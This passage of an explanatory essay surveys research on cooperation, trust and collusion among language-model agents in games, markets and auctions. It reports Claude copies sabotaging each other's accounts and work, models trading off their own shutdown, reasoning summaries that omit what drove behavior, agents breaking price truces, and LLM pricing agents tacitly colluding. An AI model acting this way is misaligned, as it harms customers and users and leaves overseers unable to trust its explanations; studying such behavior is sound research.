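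Without any arrangement, this process eliminates what little cooperation there was, because GPT-4o cooperates with partners that defect, scores badly and disappears. With repetition, a mediator or a contract, the same process raises cooperation to almost 100 percent. Models that defect at the wrong moment or fail to delegate then score lower and become rarer, so the others increasingly meet partners that cooperate.

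Competition between agents therefore does not have to destroy cooperation if the rules reward cooperating. However, Nachbar's objection to Axelrod's simulation applies here too, because the result depends on which strategies are available to spread. Only six models were available, and nobody had built any of them to exploit the others.

### Why did reputation do so badly?

Reputation can help only if agents earn good records. In CoopEval's first round, when no agent had a record yet, all the models except the Gemini versions defected 50 to 100 percent of the time in the Public Goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma. Many agents therefore entered the second round with a defection on their record.

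They then had little chance to recover, because models defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. Punishing a defector also spoiled an agent's own record, as it does under image scoring. The longer records should have prevented this, but models given them cooperated less, possibly because so much history was hard to interpret.

The models also did little to reward cooperation. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. The two Gemini versions, which defected less at the start, finished with the lowest payoffs of the six models.

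The models also did not seem to weigh the future as the theory assumes. Groups cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, even though a reputation is worth less then. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58 percent of decisions, but did not mention returning a favor.

Models can respond to a reputation that someone else has established. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 with partners whose reputations were set by the experiment's design. The models cooperated about 50% more with partners that had good reputations than with those that had bad ones. But they cooperated about five times as much with partners that played generously as with partners that played an extortionate strategy, so a partner's play affected cooperation far more than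 its reputation did. In CoopEval, partners changed every round, so a model had no time to learn from its own experience how a partner played.

### Trust measured by the cost of checking

Cooperation in these games doesn't show whether a model trusts its partner or is following a rule. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust by how much agents would pay to check a teammate's work.

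In Chen's game, four agents try to escape from a room with a four-part password. Each knows the answer to one puzzle. For the other puzzles, it can see which teammates have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. An agent can pay a coin to see a puzzle and solve it alone, or it can volunteer a password. If the password is right, everyone still alive escapes, and if it is wrong, the volunteer dies. If nobody volunteers in a round, the game eliminates one agent at random.

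The same model played three of the agents, and a script controlled the fourth. Chen compared how often each model checked when it remembered earlier games with how often it checked when it remembered nothing, since some models are simply more cautious than others. The table gives the average number of checks per game:

| Model | No memory of earlier games | Scripted teammate always right | Scripted teammate wrong in the first game only |
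|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The four larger models checked roughly 60 to 85 percent less once the team had a good record. GPT-5.4 mini adjusted less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly at all.

The models also differed in which teammates they checked after a failure. GPT-5.1 aimed 7 percent of its checks at the scripted teammate's puzzle when it had no memory, and 48 percent after the early failure. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 3 to 28 percent. For the two Claude models it stayed at about a quarter, so they checked teammates who had never made a mistake as readily as the one who had.

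Two failures in a row reduced trust more than two failures far apart. Sonnet aimed 57 percent of its checks at the unreliable teammate after adjacent failures, compared with 24 percent when the failures were spread out. For Opus, the figures were 53 and 37 percent. This is hard to explain if the models were simply weighing evidence, because the number of failures was the same and the spread-out schedule included a more recent one. Chen suggests that the models carry the past forward as a short story, in which two adjacent failures mark a teammate as unreliable but two isolated ones do not. If so, an agent that cheats occasionally may get away with more than one that cheats twice in a row.

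Models that trusted their teammates also tended to do better. The model that never learned to trust came last in every scenario with failures, and 99 percent of its deaths came from the penalty for not volunteering. Chen's rules penalize hesitation heavily, so the ranking could change in a game with harsher penalties for mistakes.

The experiment measures a narrower kind of trust than the Prisoner's Dilemma requires. The scripted teammate had nothing to gain from a wrong answer, so the agents had to judge its competence, not whether it would take advantage of them. In Baier's terms, this is closer to reliance than to trust. Much of the fall in checking also had little to do with the scripted teammate. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly checked that teammate even without memory, so nearly all of the fall in its checking came from checking copies of itself less.

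Agents can remain willing to cooperate even when cooperation keeps failing. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) had groups of five identical models play a Stag Hunt in which at least three had to hunt the stag for the hunt to succeed. The software secretly reversed some players' moves and wrote a plausible justification for each reversed move. When it reversed the moves of four players, only 12 percent of hunts succeeded, though 78 percent would have succeeded with the models' original moves. The games lasted at most four rounds, so the players whose moves were not reversed had little time to notice that the hunts kept failing.

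### Longer memories

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that remembering more past rounds often harmed cooperation between AI agents. In theory it needn't, since a player can always ignore old rounds, and it should help if trust is based on past conduct.

Each of seven models played the four CoopEval games with copies of itself for up to 500 rounds, with a 99 percent chance after each round that another would follow. The models were told to aim for long-term rewards. In ten of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation stayed at 95 percent or higher however much history the players could see. In the other 18, it fell as the visible history grew.

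Some of the declines were severe. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92 percent of rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma when it could see two past rounds, but in only 21 percent when it could see 80. In the Trust Game, Gemma-3-12B's cooperation fell from 51 to 10 percent, and its payoff fell from 8.6 to 5.2. Seeing no history usually hurt cooperation too. Most of the affected models cooperated most when they could see between two and five rounds.

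A single defection explains much of the pattern, because the partner retaliates and both moves stay in view for the next 80 rounds, prompting further retaliation. When the researchers replaced the real history with an equally long, invented record of cooperation, much of the cooperation returned, so the length of the text was not the main problem. Cooperation also tended to decline less when the models answered without writing out their reasoning.

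Models that kept cooperating wrote more about future gains and less about past injuries. To test whether this reasoning affected cooperation, the researchers trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the Public Goods game. When the model could see 80 past rounds, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points in all four games, including the three it hadn't trained on. But 98 percent of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned both to think ahead and simply to cooperate. It also played only against copies of itself, and a partner that defected might have exploited it easily.

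All seven models were open, and most were fairly small. CoopEval's newer models cooperated about equally well in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma when shown two, three or four rounds, but they have not been tested with 80.

### What the instructions do

Most of these experiments give the model a goal. CoopEval instructed its agents to maximize their own points. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) goes further and tells each trader that it has "no loyalty to other agents and no obligation to cooperate." Agents that defect under such instructions are partly doing what they were told.

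Milder prompts can produce very different behavior. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models the personalities of 20 invented people, such as a woman who values keeping her word above everything and a man who always looks for a profit. Each then played 15 rounds against GPT-4.1 mini, with the payoffs from Kuipers's table, and the two chatted in Portuguese before every move. Both players cooperated in about 74 percent of rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11 percent. Kind and principled characters cooperated most consistently. The choice of model also mattered, since two of the four cooperated in most sessions whatever character they played. Proverbio and colleagues (2025), whose work Leon and colleagues discuss, found that models cooperated more when prompted in English than in Arabic or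 Mandarin.

In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (October 2026), Perrault and Wilder tested what newer models do when nobody tells them what to pursue. GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 each played an AI system that pays for its own computing with credits and is shut down if it runs out. Each model chose between work packages that earned different amounts for itself and for another AI system. Perrault and Wilder told the models that there was no correct answer and that the other system would not learn their choices.

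Fable treated a credit for almost any other system as worth as much as one for itself, and would accept its own shutdown to keep the other system running. It behaved much the same when told that future partners would see its choices. Sol was as generous as Fable with credits only when it thought the other system was a copy of itself or had similar goals. It became more generous when its choices were public, as an agent concerned about its reputation would. GLM behaved much like Sol.

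Perrault and Wilder then told the models that they were in an evaluation that would measure success by the average number of credits a model earned. Sol and GLM became much less willing to give anything up, and Fable began to favor its own copies over other systems. Since one sentence about how success is measured changed the models' behavior this way, CoopEval's instruction to maximize points probably accounts for much of the defection it found.

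These choices are not a Prisoner's Dilemma, because the other system makes no move of its own. The model is deciding how generous to be and runs no risk of betrayal. The credits were also imaginary, and some models mentioned that they might be in a test or simulation, GLM in 19 percent of its ordinary responses and Fable in 4 percent. Perrault and Wilder expect current models to behave differently in another setting.

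They also compared the models' choices with their stated reasons. In several cases, Sol changed its behavior when its choices became public, but the summaries of its reasoning hardly mentioned reputation. A partner could not have relied on Sol's explanation to learn why it was cooperating.

It is unclear whether models favor copies of themselves because they are copies. Sol often let itself be shut down so that its "continuation" could earn 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for a "fork," although the prompt described the two identically apart from that word. By contrast, Cuhel, Za and Panos analyzed over 200,000 decisions by seven leading models in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* and found that identity had no separate effect. The models cooperated as much with a stranger likely to make the same choice as with a copy of themselves. This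 is the similarity reasoning that Kundu and colleagues tested with scores.

### Do they play like people?

Researchers sometimes use language models as stand-ins for people in simulations, so it would be useful if the models behaved much as people do. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used language models to repeat a large experiment in which people had played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbors in a network. On one of the networks, 625 players had four neighbors each and chose a single move for all of them in every round. A player got 7 from each neighbor for mutual cooperation, 10 for defecting alone and nothing otherwise. Defecting was only weakly dominant, because either move earned nothing against a defector.

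Nine open models cooperated at very different levels. A version of Llama 4 came closest to the human results, with cooperation that fell early and then settled, as it had among people. On the network with four neighbors, people cooperated 37 percent of the time and Llama 29 percent. Part of this agreement comes from choosing the closest match among nine models.

Individual people and models behaved much less alike. Some people cooperated often and others hardly ever, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, compared with 7 for the copies of Llama. The models also reacted differently than people did to what their neighbors had just done. Replacing a fifth of the models with players that moved at random brought the fluctuations in cooperation closer to the human pattern on both fixed networks, but the models still reacted differently to their neighbors.

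Lack of variety among agents can undermine cooperation. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which Claude agents could talk to one another. They all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. In a human group, some players would probably have kept cooperating for longer, and the others could have resumed cooperating with them.

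Mixing models doesn't reliably improve cooperation. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested five commercially available models in a game where a group must jointly contribute enough to avert a possible loss. Groups mixing Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20 succeeded every time, while groups mixing Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B succeeded only 9 percent of the time. Raising the risk of loss from 10 to 90 percent barely changed either result. Even at 10 percent risk, most pairings of models succeeded in at least 66 percent of their games, which suggests that the nearly universal defection in CoopEval doesn't extend to every shared problem.

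### Agents at work and in markets

The Prisoner's Dilemma is one of the most written-about games, and models have been trained on much of that writing, which may be why CoopEval's models did better in it than in the other three games. A model that plays tit-for-tat may be recalling Axelrod's tournament, and might not recognize the same problem in a dispute over a late delivery. It also loses nothing when its score is low. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that toy experiments with current models cannot provide robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in real settings, and proposes studying particular properties of agents instead.

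In a more realistic test, Anthropic asked three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about the others. The agents soon took one another for saboteurs. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that kept shutting down their rivals' work. In 120 trials per model, most conflicts between copies of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never resolved, while copies of the newer Mythos 5 reached a truce 98 percent of the time. Some agents apologized, removed their malicious code and asked a human to decide. Greater capability alone did not ensure cooperation, since the Mythos models sometimes locked the others out before making peace.

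In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees, who did not intervene once trading had begun. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met and exchanged the items.

The agents had little opportunity to betray anyone. They were trading on behalf of colleagues who had agreed in advance to honor the deals, and Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive. The experiment therefore shows that agents can find gains from trade when somebody else guarantees delivery.

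It also shows that the gains may go mostly to one side. In parallel markets where some employees had the stronger Opus 4.5 and others the weaker Haiku 4.5, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was only $12. Employees rated the deals as equally fair whichever model represented them. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices after Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of sellers who did this. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a simulation of consumer markets that also found unbalanced results when agents negotiated without an intermediary.

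Agents behaved worse when they were competing for profit. The company Andon Labs had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 run rival vending machines in a simulation. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, and so, like Ashley, undercut everyone who had kept the agreement by one cent.

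According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, the GPT model broke two and Kimi broke one. These totals don't show which model was the least reliable partner, because a model that makes more truces has more to break. The sellers broke truces even though they could watch each other's prices and would meet again the next day.

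## When does a trustworthy agent get exploited or harm outsiders?

When Sol broke the vending machines' truce, Sol's customers saved a cent a bottle. If the truce had held, the price would have stayed up for everyone. So an agent that keeps an agreement can lose money to a partner that breaks it, and if both keep it, the cost may fall on people outside the agreement.

### Do people keep faith with machines?

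In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) had people in the United States play simple games once for money against either another person or an AI agent. In their Trust Game, the first player can end the game immediately, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gave each player 70 points and mutual defection gave each 30. If only one player defected, the defector got 100 and the cooperator got nothing. The AI agents cooperated as often as people in the same role had.

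Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), repeated both games with 600 people in Japan. The table shows how many people cooperated:

| | With a person | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust Game, second player, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust Game, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
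| Prisoner's Dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

Among American second players in the Trust Game, 79 percent expected a person to trust them and 83 percent expected an AI agent to. But they took advantage of an AI agent's trust more often than a person's.

Americans exploited AI agents when doing so earned them more points, but they don't seem to have been trying to finish ahead of the agents. In a Stag Hunt, a player who defects against a cooperator finishes ahead but earns only 50 points, instead of the 100 they would get by cooperating too. Americans cooperated in that game about as often with AI agents (80 percent) as with people (86 percent).

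Guilt may explain the difference between the countries. On a scale from 0 to 6, people in Japan who had exploited an AI agent rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, and Americans rated theirs at 0.7. But people gave these ratings after playing, so the ratings can't prove that guilt would have stopped anyone. The contrast between the countries was clear only in the Trust Game.

These rates determine how much an agent that always trusts will earn. If the second player shares with probability p, the first player earns an average of 70p points by trusting and 30 by stopping, so trusting earns more only if p is above 43 percent. An AI agent that trusted Americans would average 23.8 points, less than the 30 it would get by stopping. A person who trusted Americans would average 52.5 points, and an AI agent that trusted people in Japan would average 39.2.

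Exploiting an artificial agent can harm the person it plays for. In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) had people play the Prisoner's Dilemma with an artificial agent that acted on behalf of a human. People cooperated with the agent as readily as with another person in one-shot games, but less in games with a fixed number of rounds, where some defected while expecting the agent to cooperate.

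The gap appeared only in the repeated game, which is odd because a partner can retaliate there. Perhaps some people assumed the agent would keep cooperating whatever they did. The one-shot result also differs from the American one, possibly because there was a human behind the agent.

Exploitation isn't inevitable. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against GPT-5.2, with no known last round, and chatted with it between moves or at the start. They cooperated often, and at first about as much as pairs of humans had in an earlier experiment.

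AI can also affect how people treat one another. Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, found that people contributed less to a common pot when they knew others in their group were allowed to consult AI. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, describes a study in which people trusted and cooperated less when AI made the other side's decisions, but behaved normally when they weren't sure whether AI was deciding. The two results are hard to reconcile, since Kube's participants also couldn't be sure whether others were using AI.

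### Letting the agent pay

An agent's own user can exploit it too. *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) simulates groups of five in which each member can put $1 into a pot. The pot is multiplied by r, and everyone gets an equal share. If r is 3, a member gets back only 60 cents from their own dollar and so loses 40 cents by contributing, but each member gains $2 if all five contribute. Contributing pays for itself only if r is at least 5.

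Hintze and Adami replaced some of the group with AI agents and tried three rules for them:

- **The agents always contribute.** Each agent's dollar brings you 60 cents whether or not you contribute, so you still save 40 cents by keeping your own dollar. The simulated players became no more cooperative.
- **Each player controls the agents around it.** The agents pay their own dollar. Players evolved to make the agents contribute while contributing nothing themselves.
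- **The agents copy the player.** If half of your four neighbors are agents, two more dollars go into the pot when you contribute. You then get back 3 × 3/5 = $1.80 for your $1.

If a share ρ of a player's k neighbors are agents that copy the player, contributing is worthwhile for the player when r is at least (k + 1)/(ρk + 1). In a group of five, this threshold falls from 5 when no neighbors are agents to 2.5 when a quarter are, and to 1 when all are.

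*Can AI make society less selfish?* (Kish, 2026), the university's announcement, credits the agents with overriding natural human greed. But no humans took part, and the agents could copy players perfectly. The model also leaves out where the agents' money comes from. In a market, each agent spends its owner's money, and the owner would want a reason to match a stranger's contribution. The result about control looks more realistic, because people will readily let an agent be generous with someone else's money.

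### Being able to say no

A trustworthy agent does not have to cooperate unconditionally, because it can decline a deal before a partner has accepted any vulnerability. For example, an AI agent that stops at 30 points in the Trust Game does not betray anyone.

In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), 1,152 people played the Prisoner's Dilemma after talking with their partners. Some were paired with an AI agent designed to help them, others with a selfish agent, and others with a "fair" agent that weighted its own interest slightly above the joint interest. People cooperated with the fair agents as much as with other people, but cooperated less with the helpful and selfish ones. People may be less likely to take advantage of a partner that clearly has its own interests.

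Walking away also works against other agents. GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a competition in which people from over 40 countries designed agents that negotiated with one another more than 180,000 times. One agent had instructions to win by ruthless tactics, without regard to fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, and it made few deals and little profit.

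Warm agents did better, but an agent can be warm without being trustworthy. The agent "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all, and then to use what it learned "to get every drop of value" out of the deal. A partner who trusted it because it seemed warm would have told it too much.

An agent can also limit how much it has at risk. Suppose a seller's agent has to ship $1,000 of goods before the buyer pays. If it ships everything at once, a dishonest buyer can take all $1,000 of goods. If it ships ten lots of $100 and waits for payment after each, the buyer can take only one lot without paying, and won't receive the rest. The last lot is still at risk because no later shipment depends on paying for it. The agent also needs its owner's permission to stop shipping when a payment doesn't arrive, which it won't have if the owner insists that every order go out on time.

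### Honor among stamp dealers

When Hamermesh auctioned a $20 bill to eight students, they could keep their word to one another only by getting it for a cent, at his expense. Bidders in real auctions also collude against sellers, and some keep it up for years.

Economists call a group of bidders who agree not to compete a *bidding ring*. From about 1980 until 1997, a ring of stamp dealers bought collections at auction, mostly in New York. It had eleven members by the end. In *A Study of the Internal Organization of a Bidding Cartel*, Asker (2010) analyzed a year of the ring's records, which he got from the New York Attorney General's antitrust bureau.

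Before each public auction, members sent sealed bids to a taxi driver who worked for the ring. Whoever bid highest on a lot won the right to it. The driver usually went to the auction and bid on the winner's behalf, up to the amount of the sealed bid. If he got the lot for less than other members had bid, the winner paid those members for not competing at the auction.

In June 1997, the ring bought a lot at Sotheby's for $6,750:

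| Dealer | Sealed bid | Side payment |
|---|---|---|
| A | $9,000 | pays $625 |
| G | $8,000 | receives $437.50 |
| B | $7,500 | receives $187.50 |
| J | $5,100 | none |

If G would really have paid $8,000, A saved $1,250 by not having to outbid him, and passed on half of it. The ring divided the money in steps. B and G had both bid at least $7,500, so they shared half of the $750 between the price and that amount. Only G had bid the next $500, up to $8,000, so he got half of that too. J wouldn't have affected the price, so he got nothing.

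These payments gave members a reason to stand aside, which the bidders in Agranov and Yariv's experiment lacked when they could only talk. The driver did the bidding and stopped at the agreed limit, which removed most of the opportunity to cheat. A member who bid against him would have had to do it in an open auction, where others could notice. The dealers settled accounts every quarter, so a cheat also stood to lose future payments. In the early years, the ring expelled one member for not paying what he owed and another who seemed interested only in collecting side payments.

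The dealers also had to trust the driver, because he knew everyone's bids and could have sold the information. They paid him $30 an hour, plus $50 from each member active in an auction. According to sworn testimony, he never revealed a bid early. Asker found no record of members secretly competing with the ring, though some cheating may have gone unnoticed.

Sellers lost money because of this good faith. Asker estimates that the ring lowered the price in 27 percent of the auctions it won, by an average of 17 percent. Averaged over all the lots the ring won, the loss to sellers was between $27 and $37 per lot.

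More surprisingly, other bidders lost at least as much. A member's side payment rose with the sealed bid, so members bid more than they thought a lot was worth. A dealer who valued a lot at $800 would bid about $877. The driver then used these inflated bids as his limits in the public auction, so he sometimes made outsiders pay more or won stamps that an outsider valued more highly. The losses are uncertain because Asker had to infer what people would have bid without the ring, and the estimates cover only lots that two members wanted.

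The ring gained about $26 per lot it won. It collapsed when a dealer who didn't belong to it went to the authorities.

### High prices without a promise

The stamp dealers needed sealed bids, side payments and a driver, but pricing software can get a similar result without any agreement. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that two programs could learn by trial and error to keep prices *supracompetitive*, meaning above the equilibrium of the one-shot game. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates from experience how much each choice will eventually earn. They learned to respond to a price cut by lowering their own prices, then gradually raising them again.

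Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) point out in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that companies might not use such programs because the programs need long, costly training and competitors can easily exploit them. A language model needs no further training, so Fish and colleagues tested whether it would keep prices high too.

In one experiment, two competing firms each used a pricing agent that was told, in plain language, to maximize long-term profit. After every period, each agent saw both prices and its own sales. The agents could not communicate, and they did not know how demand depended on price or that the competitor was a program. Their instructions did not suggest colluding or punishing price cuts.

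Prices quickly rose above competitive levels, and small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high they went. When the instructions repeated that long-term profit mattered, the two firms earned nearly as much as a monopolist owning both would have. Prices were lower, but still above competitive levels, when the instructions mentioned that a lower price could increase sales.

The agents' written reasoning often mentioned the danger of a price war. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset a simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's reasoning with a passage from another run about avoiding price wars. The agents then set substantially higher prices than without the change. The results held with GPT-5.2 in the August 2026 version. They also held in first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, as in Hamermesh's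 classroom.

The agents in these experiments made no promises, but each left itself open to being undercut and relied on the other's interest in avoiding a price war. Russell Hardin might have called that trust. The effect on customers is the same as if the agents had secretly agreed to fix prices.

### How robust are the high prices?

Markets with different kinds of agents may be more competitive. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that high prices are harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other, because the less patient agent gains more by cutting its price. Suppose one seller's δ is 0.9 and the other's is 0.4. An equal split of the market fails under Ivaldi and colleagues' formula, because the second seller would need a δ of at least 0.5. Giving that seller 60 percent of the market would sustain high prices, but the agents would have to find that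 division without discussing it.

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market where two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one gets all the customers, which should make high prices especially hard to maintain. They first paired each of seven ordinary learning programs with every other and with itself. After ten million periods, prices had become competitive in 20 of the 21 pairings without a method called UCB and in five of the seven with it.

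How language models set prices against copies of themselves depended on how the researchers set them up. Agents that chose a price every period and saw the full history, including the competitor's prices, could keep prices high. Other agents chose only about once every 25 periods. They saw a summary of their own profits and answered with probabilities for different prices. These agents moved toward competitive prices.

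When the researchers mixed the two, they sometimes saw a pattern that no repeated agreement would produce. One agent set a high price, and the other learned to profit by charging less. The first agent then briefly cut its price to win some sales before raising it again. Both prices could stay above cost throughout.

Bichler and colleagues conclude that to judge a pricing agent, regulators need to know what information it receives and how often it acts, as well as its model and instructions. Their market is simpler than most real ones because a seller with a slightly higher price loses every customer.

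### What American courts have made of it

The leading cases of 2025 and 2026 involve software that several competitors shared. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Tenants and governments accused the company of using landlords' confidential data to recommend rents to their competitors.

According to Mondaq's *2025 Antitrust Round-Up*, 26 companies agreed in November 2025 to pay a total of $141.8 million, including $50 million from the landlord Greystar. Greystar agreed to pay another $7 million to settle with nine states. RealPage settled with the Justice Department the same month and accepted a court-appointed monitor. RealPage may no longer market software that uses competitors' sensitive data if the data is less than a year old or concerns current leases. Neither RealPage nor the companies admitted liability.

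The Justice Department has since proposed a judgment against another landlord, Willow Bridge. Crowell's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision* explains that the department holds it needs no evidence of a backroom deal or direct contact between competitors. In its view, landlords can take part in collusion by adopting and using the software.

Federal appeals courts have disagreed about lawsuits by guests against casino-hotels that used the same pricing software. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the Las Vegas case, but on July 29, 2026, the Third Circuit let the Atlantic City case go ahead. Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas* calls the Third Circuit the first federal appeals court to let such a claim survive a motion to dismiss.

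Mondaq's *Third Circuit Permits Algorithmic Pricing Case Against Atlantic City Hotels To Proceed* attributes the difference to what the guests alleged about data. The Las Vegas guests didn't claim that the software combined the hotels' confidential information, while the Atlantic City guests claimed that each hotel benefited from its competitors' private data and knew that the others did too. The Atlantic City hotels allegedly accepted about 90 percent of the recommended rates, which rose even as occupancy fell. They could override a recommendation, but the software allegedly scored them on how often they did.

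If the allegations are true, the scoring made departures from the plan visible, which was one of the things the stamp dealers' driver did. The court has not decided whether the allegations are true, and it said that pricing algorithms are not inherently unlawful.

These cases depend on shared data and signs of an agreement. The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiments had no common provider of private data and no contact except through prices, so a similar claim against their owners would be harder to make. But Fish and colleagues quote a Justice Department official, Daniel Glad, who warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance," so owners still can't ignore what their agents do.

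### Two buyers and one crop

Companies such as Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to GlobeNewswire. Suppose two canneries each have an agent that buys tomatoes from the same growers. The crop is 1,000 tonnes, and a tonne is worth $110 to either cannery. Each agent offers $80 or $90 a tonne. The higher offer gets the whole crop, and equal offers split it. The canneries' profits are:

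| | Other agent offers $80 | Other agent offers $90 |
|---|---|---|
| **You offer $80** | $15,000 each | you $0, other $20,000 |
| **You offer $90** | you $20,000, other $0 | $10,000 each |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma between the canneries, and two trustworthy agents could solve it by agreeing to offer $80. Each cannery would gain $5,000, all of it at the expense of the growers, who would get $80,000 for their crop instead of $90,000.

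Each agent has a duty to its user, the cannery, which wants cheap tomatoes but also wants to stay out of court. The stamp dealers' case shows that American antitrust authorities pursue buyers as well as sellers for fixing prices. An agent that arranges an illegal deal to save $5,000 may therefore be serving its user badly.

If the agents have made no agreement, each can offer $90 without betraying anybody. The choice is harder if an agent has already agreed to offer $80, perhaps because its user told it to, and then recognizes that the deal is collusion.

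If the agent keeps its word, the growers lose $10,000. If it secretly offers $90, the growers get the full price and its own user earns $20,000, but the other cannery gets nothing. Ashley did roughly the same thing. If the agent called this a service to the growers, that justification would be suspect because its own user profits.

Withdrawing openly while the other agent can still change its offer would be better. Both then offer $90, and each cannery earns $10,000. The agent has broken the agreement, but it hasn't taken advantage of a partner who relied on it. The other cannery loses only the $5,000 it would have made at the growers' expense.

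Even if it is too late for the other agent to change its offer, the first agent can buy the whole crop at $90 and sell half to the other cannery at cost. The growers again get $90,000 and each cannery $10,000. But the first agent's user would give up $10,000 that it could have made by keeping the whole crop. If the user refuses, the agent can't protect both the growers and its partner.

A loyal agent can fail its user without making any deal. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research on online markets where platforms and sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of shopping agents built on language models. Users pay more as a result, even though their agents haven't betrayed anyone and the sellers have no agreement with each other.

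### Should agents refuse profitable agreements?

One view is that developers should build agents to refuse deals like the canneries', even when the user wants the deal. The growers have no say in the deal and may never learn of it. If thousands of companies use the same few models, building this refusal into one model could prevent many cartels, whereas investigators would have to find them one at a time. Users would benefit too if the refusal kept them out of cases like RealPage's. An agent that accepts any profitable deal with a competitor is also hard for suppliers to trust, even if it keeps its word to that competitor.

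The opposing view is that companies should answer for their agents' deals and that programs are bad at judging which deals are harmful. Suppose the canneries' agents agree to share a truck, which saves each cannery $1,000 at nobody else's expense. A cautious agent might refuse because the canneries compete. A company whose agent keeps turning down useful deals will look for a less scrupulous agent. Developers would also be deciding questions of competition law that appeals courts are still working out.

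The objection is strongest against a broad rule. A narrow rule against agreeing with a competitor on prices, bids or market shares would rule out the $80 offer but not the truck. It would also have ruled out the vending machines' truce. It would forbid some lawful arrangements too, such as a joint bid for a job too big for either company, but a human could approve those.

But an agent that never makes such agreements could still keep prices high the way Fish and colleagues' agents did. Forbidding it to consider how a competitor will respond to a price cut would be a much greater restriction, and hard to enforce, since anyone who sets prices thinks about that. Changing what agents can see, as the RealPage settlement does for confidential data, may be more practical. This is harder with public prices, because buyers need to see them to compare. Hiding them from agents might not be enough either,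 since prices in Bichler and colleagues' mixed markets could stay high even when one agent couldn't see its competitor's.
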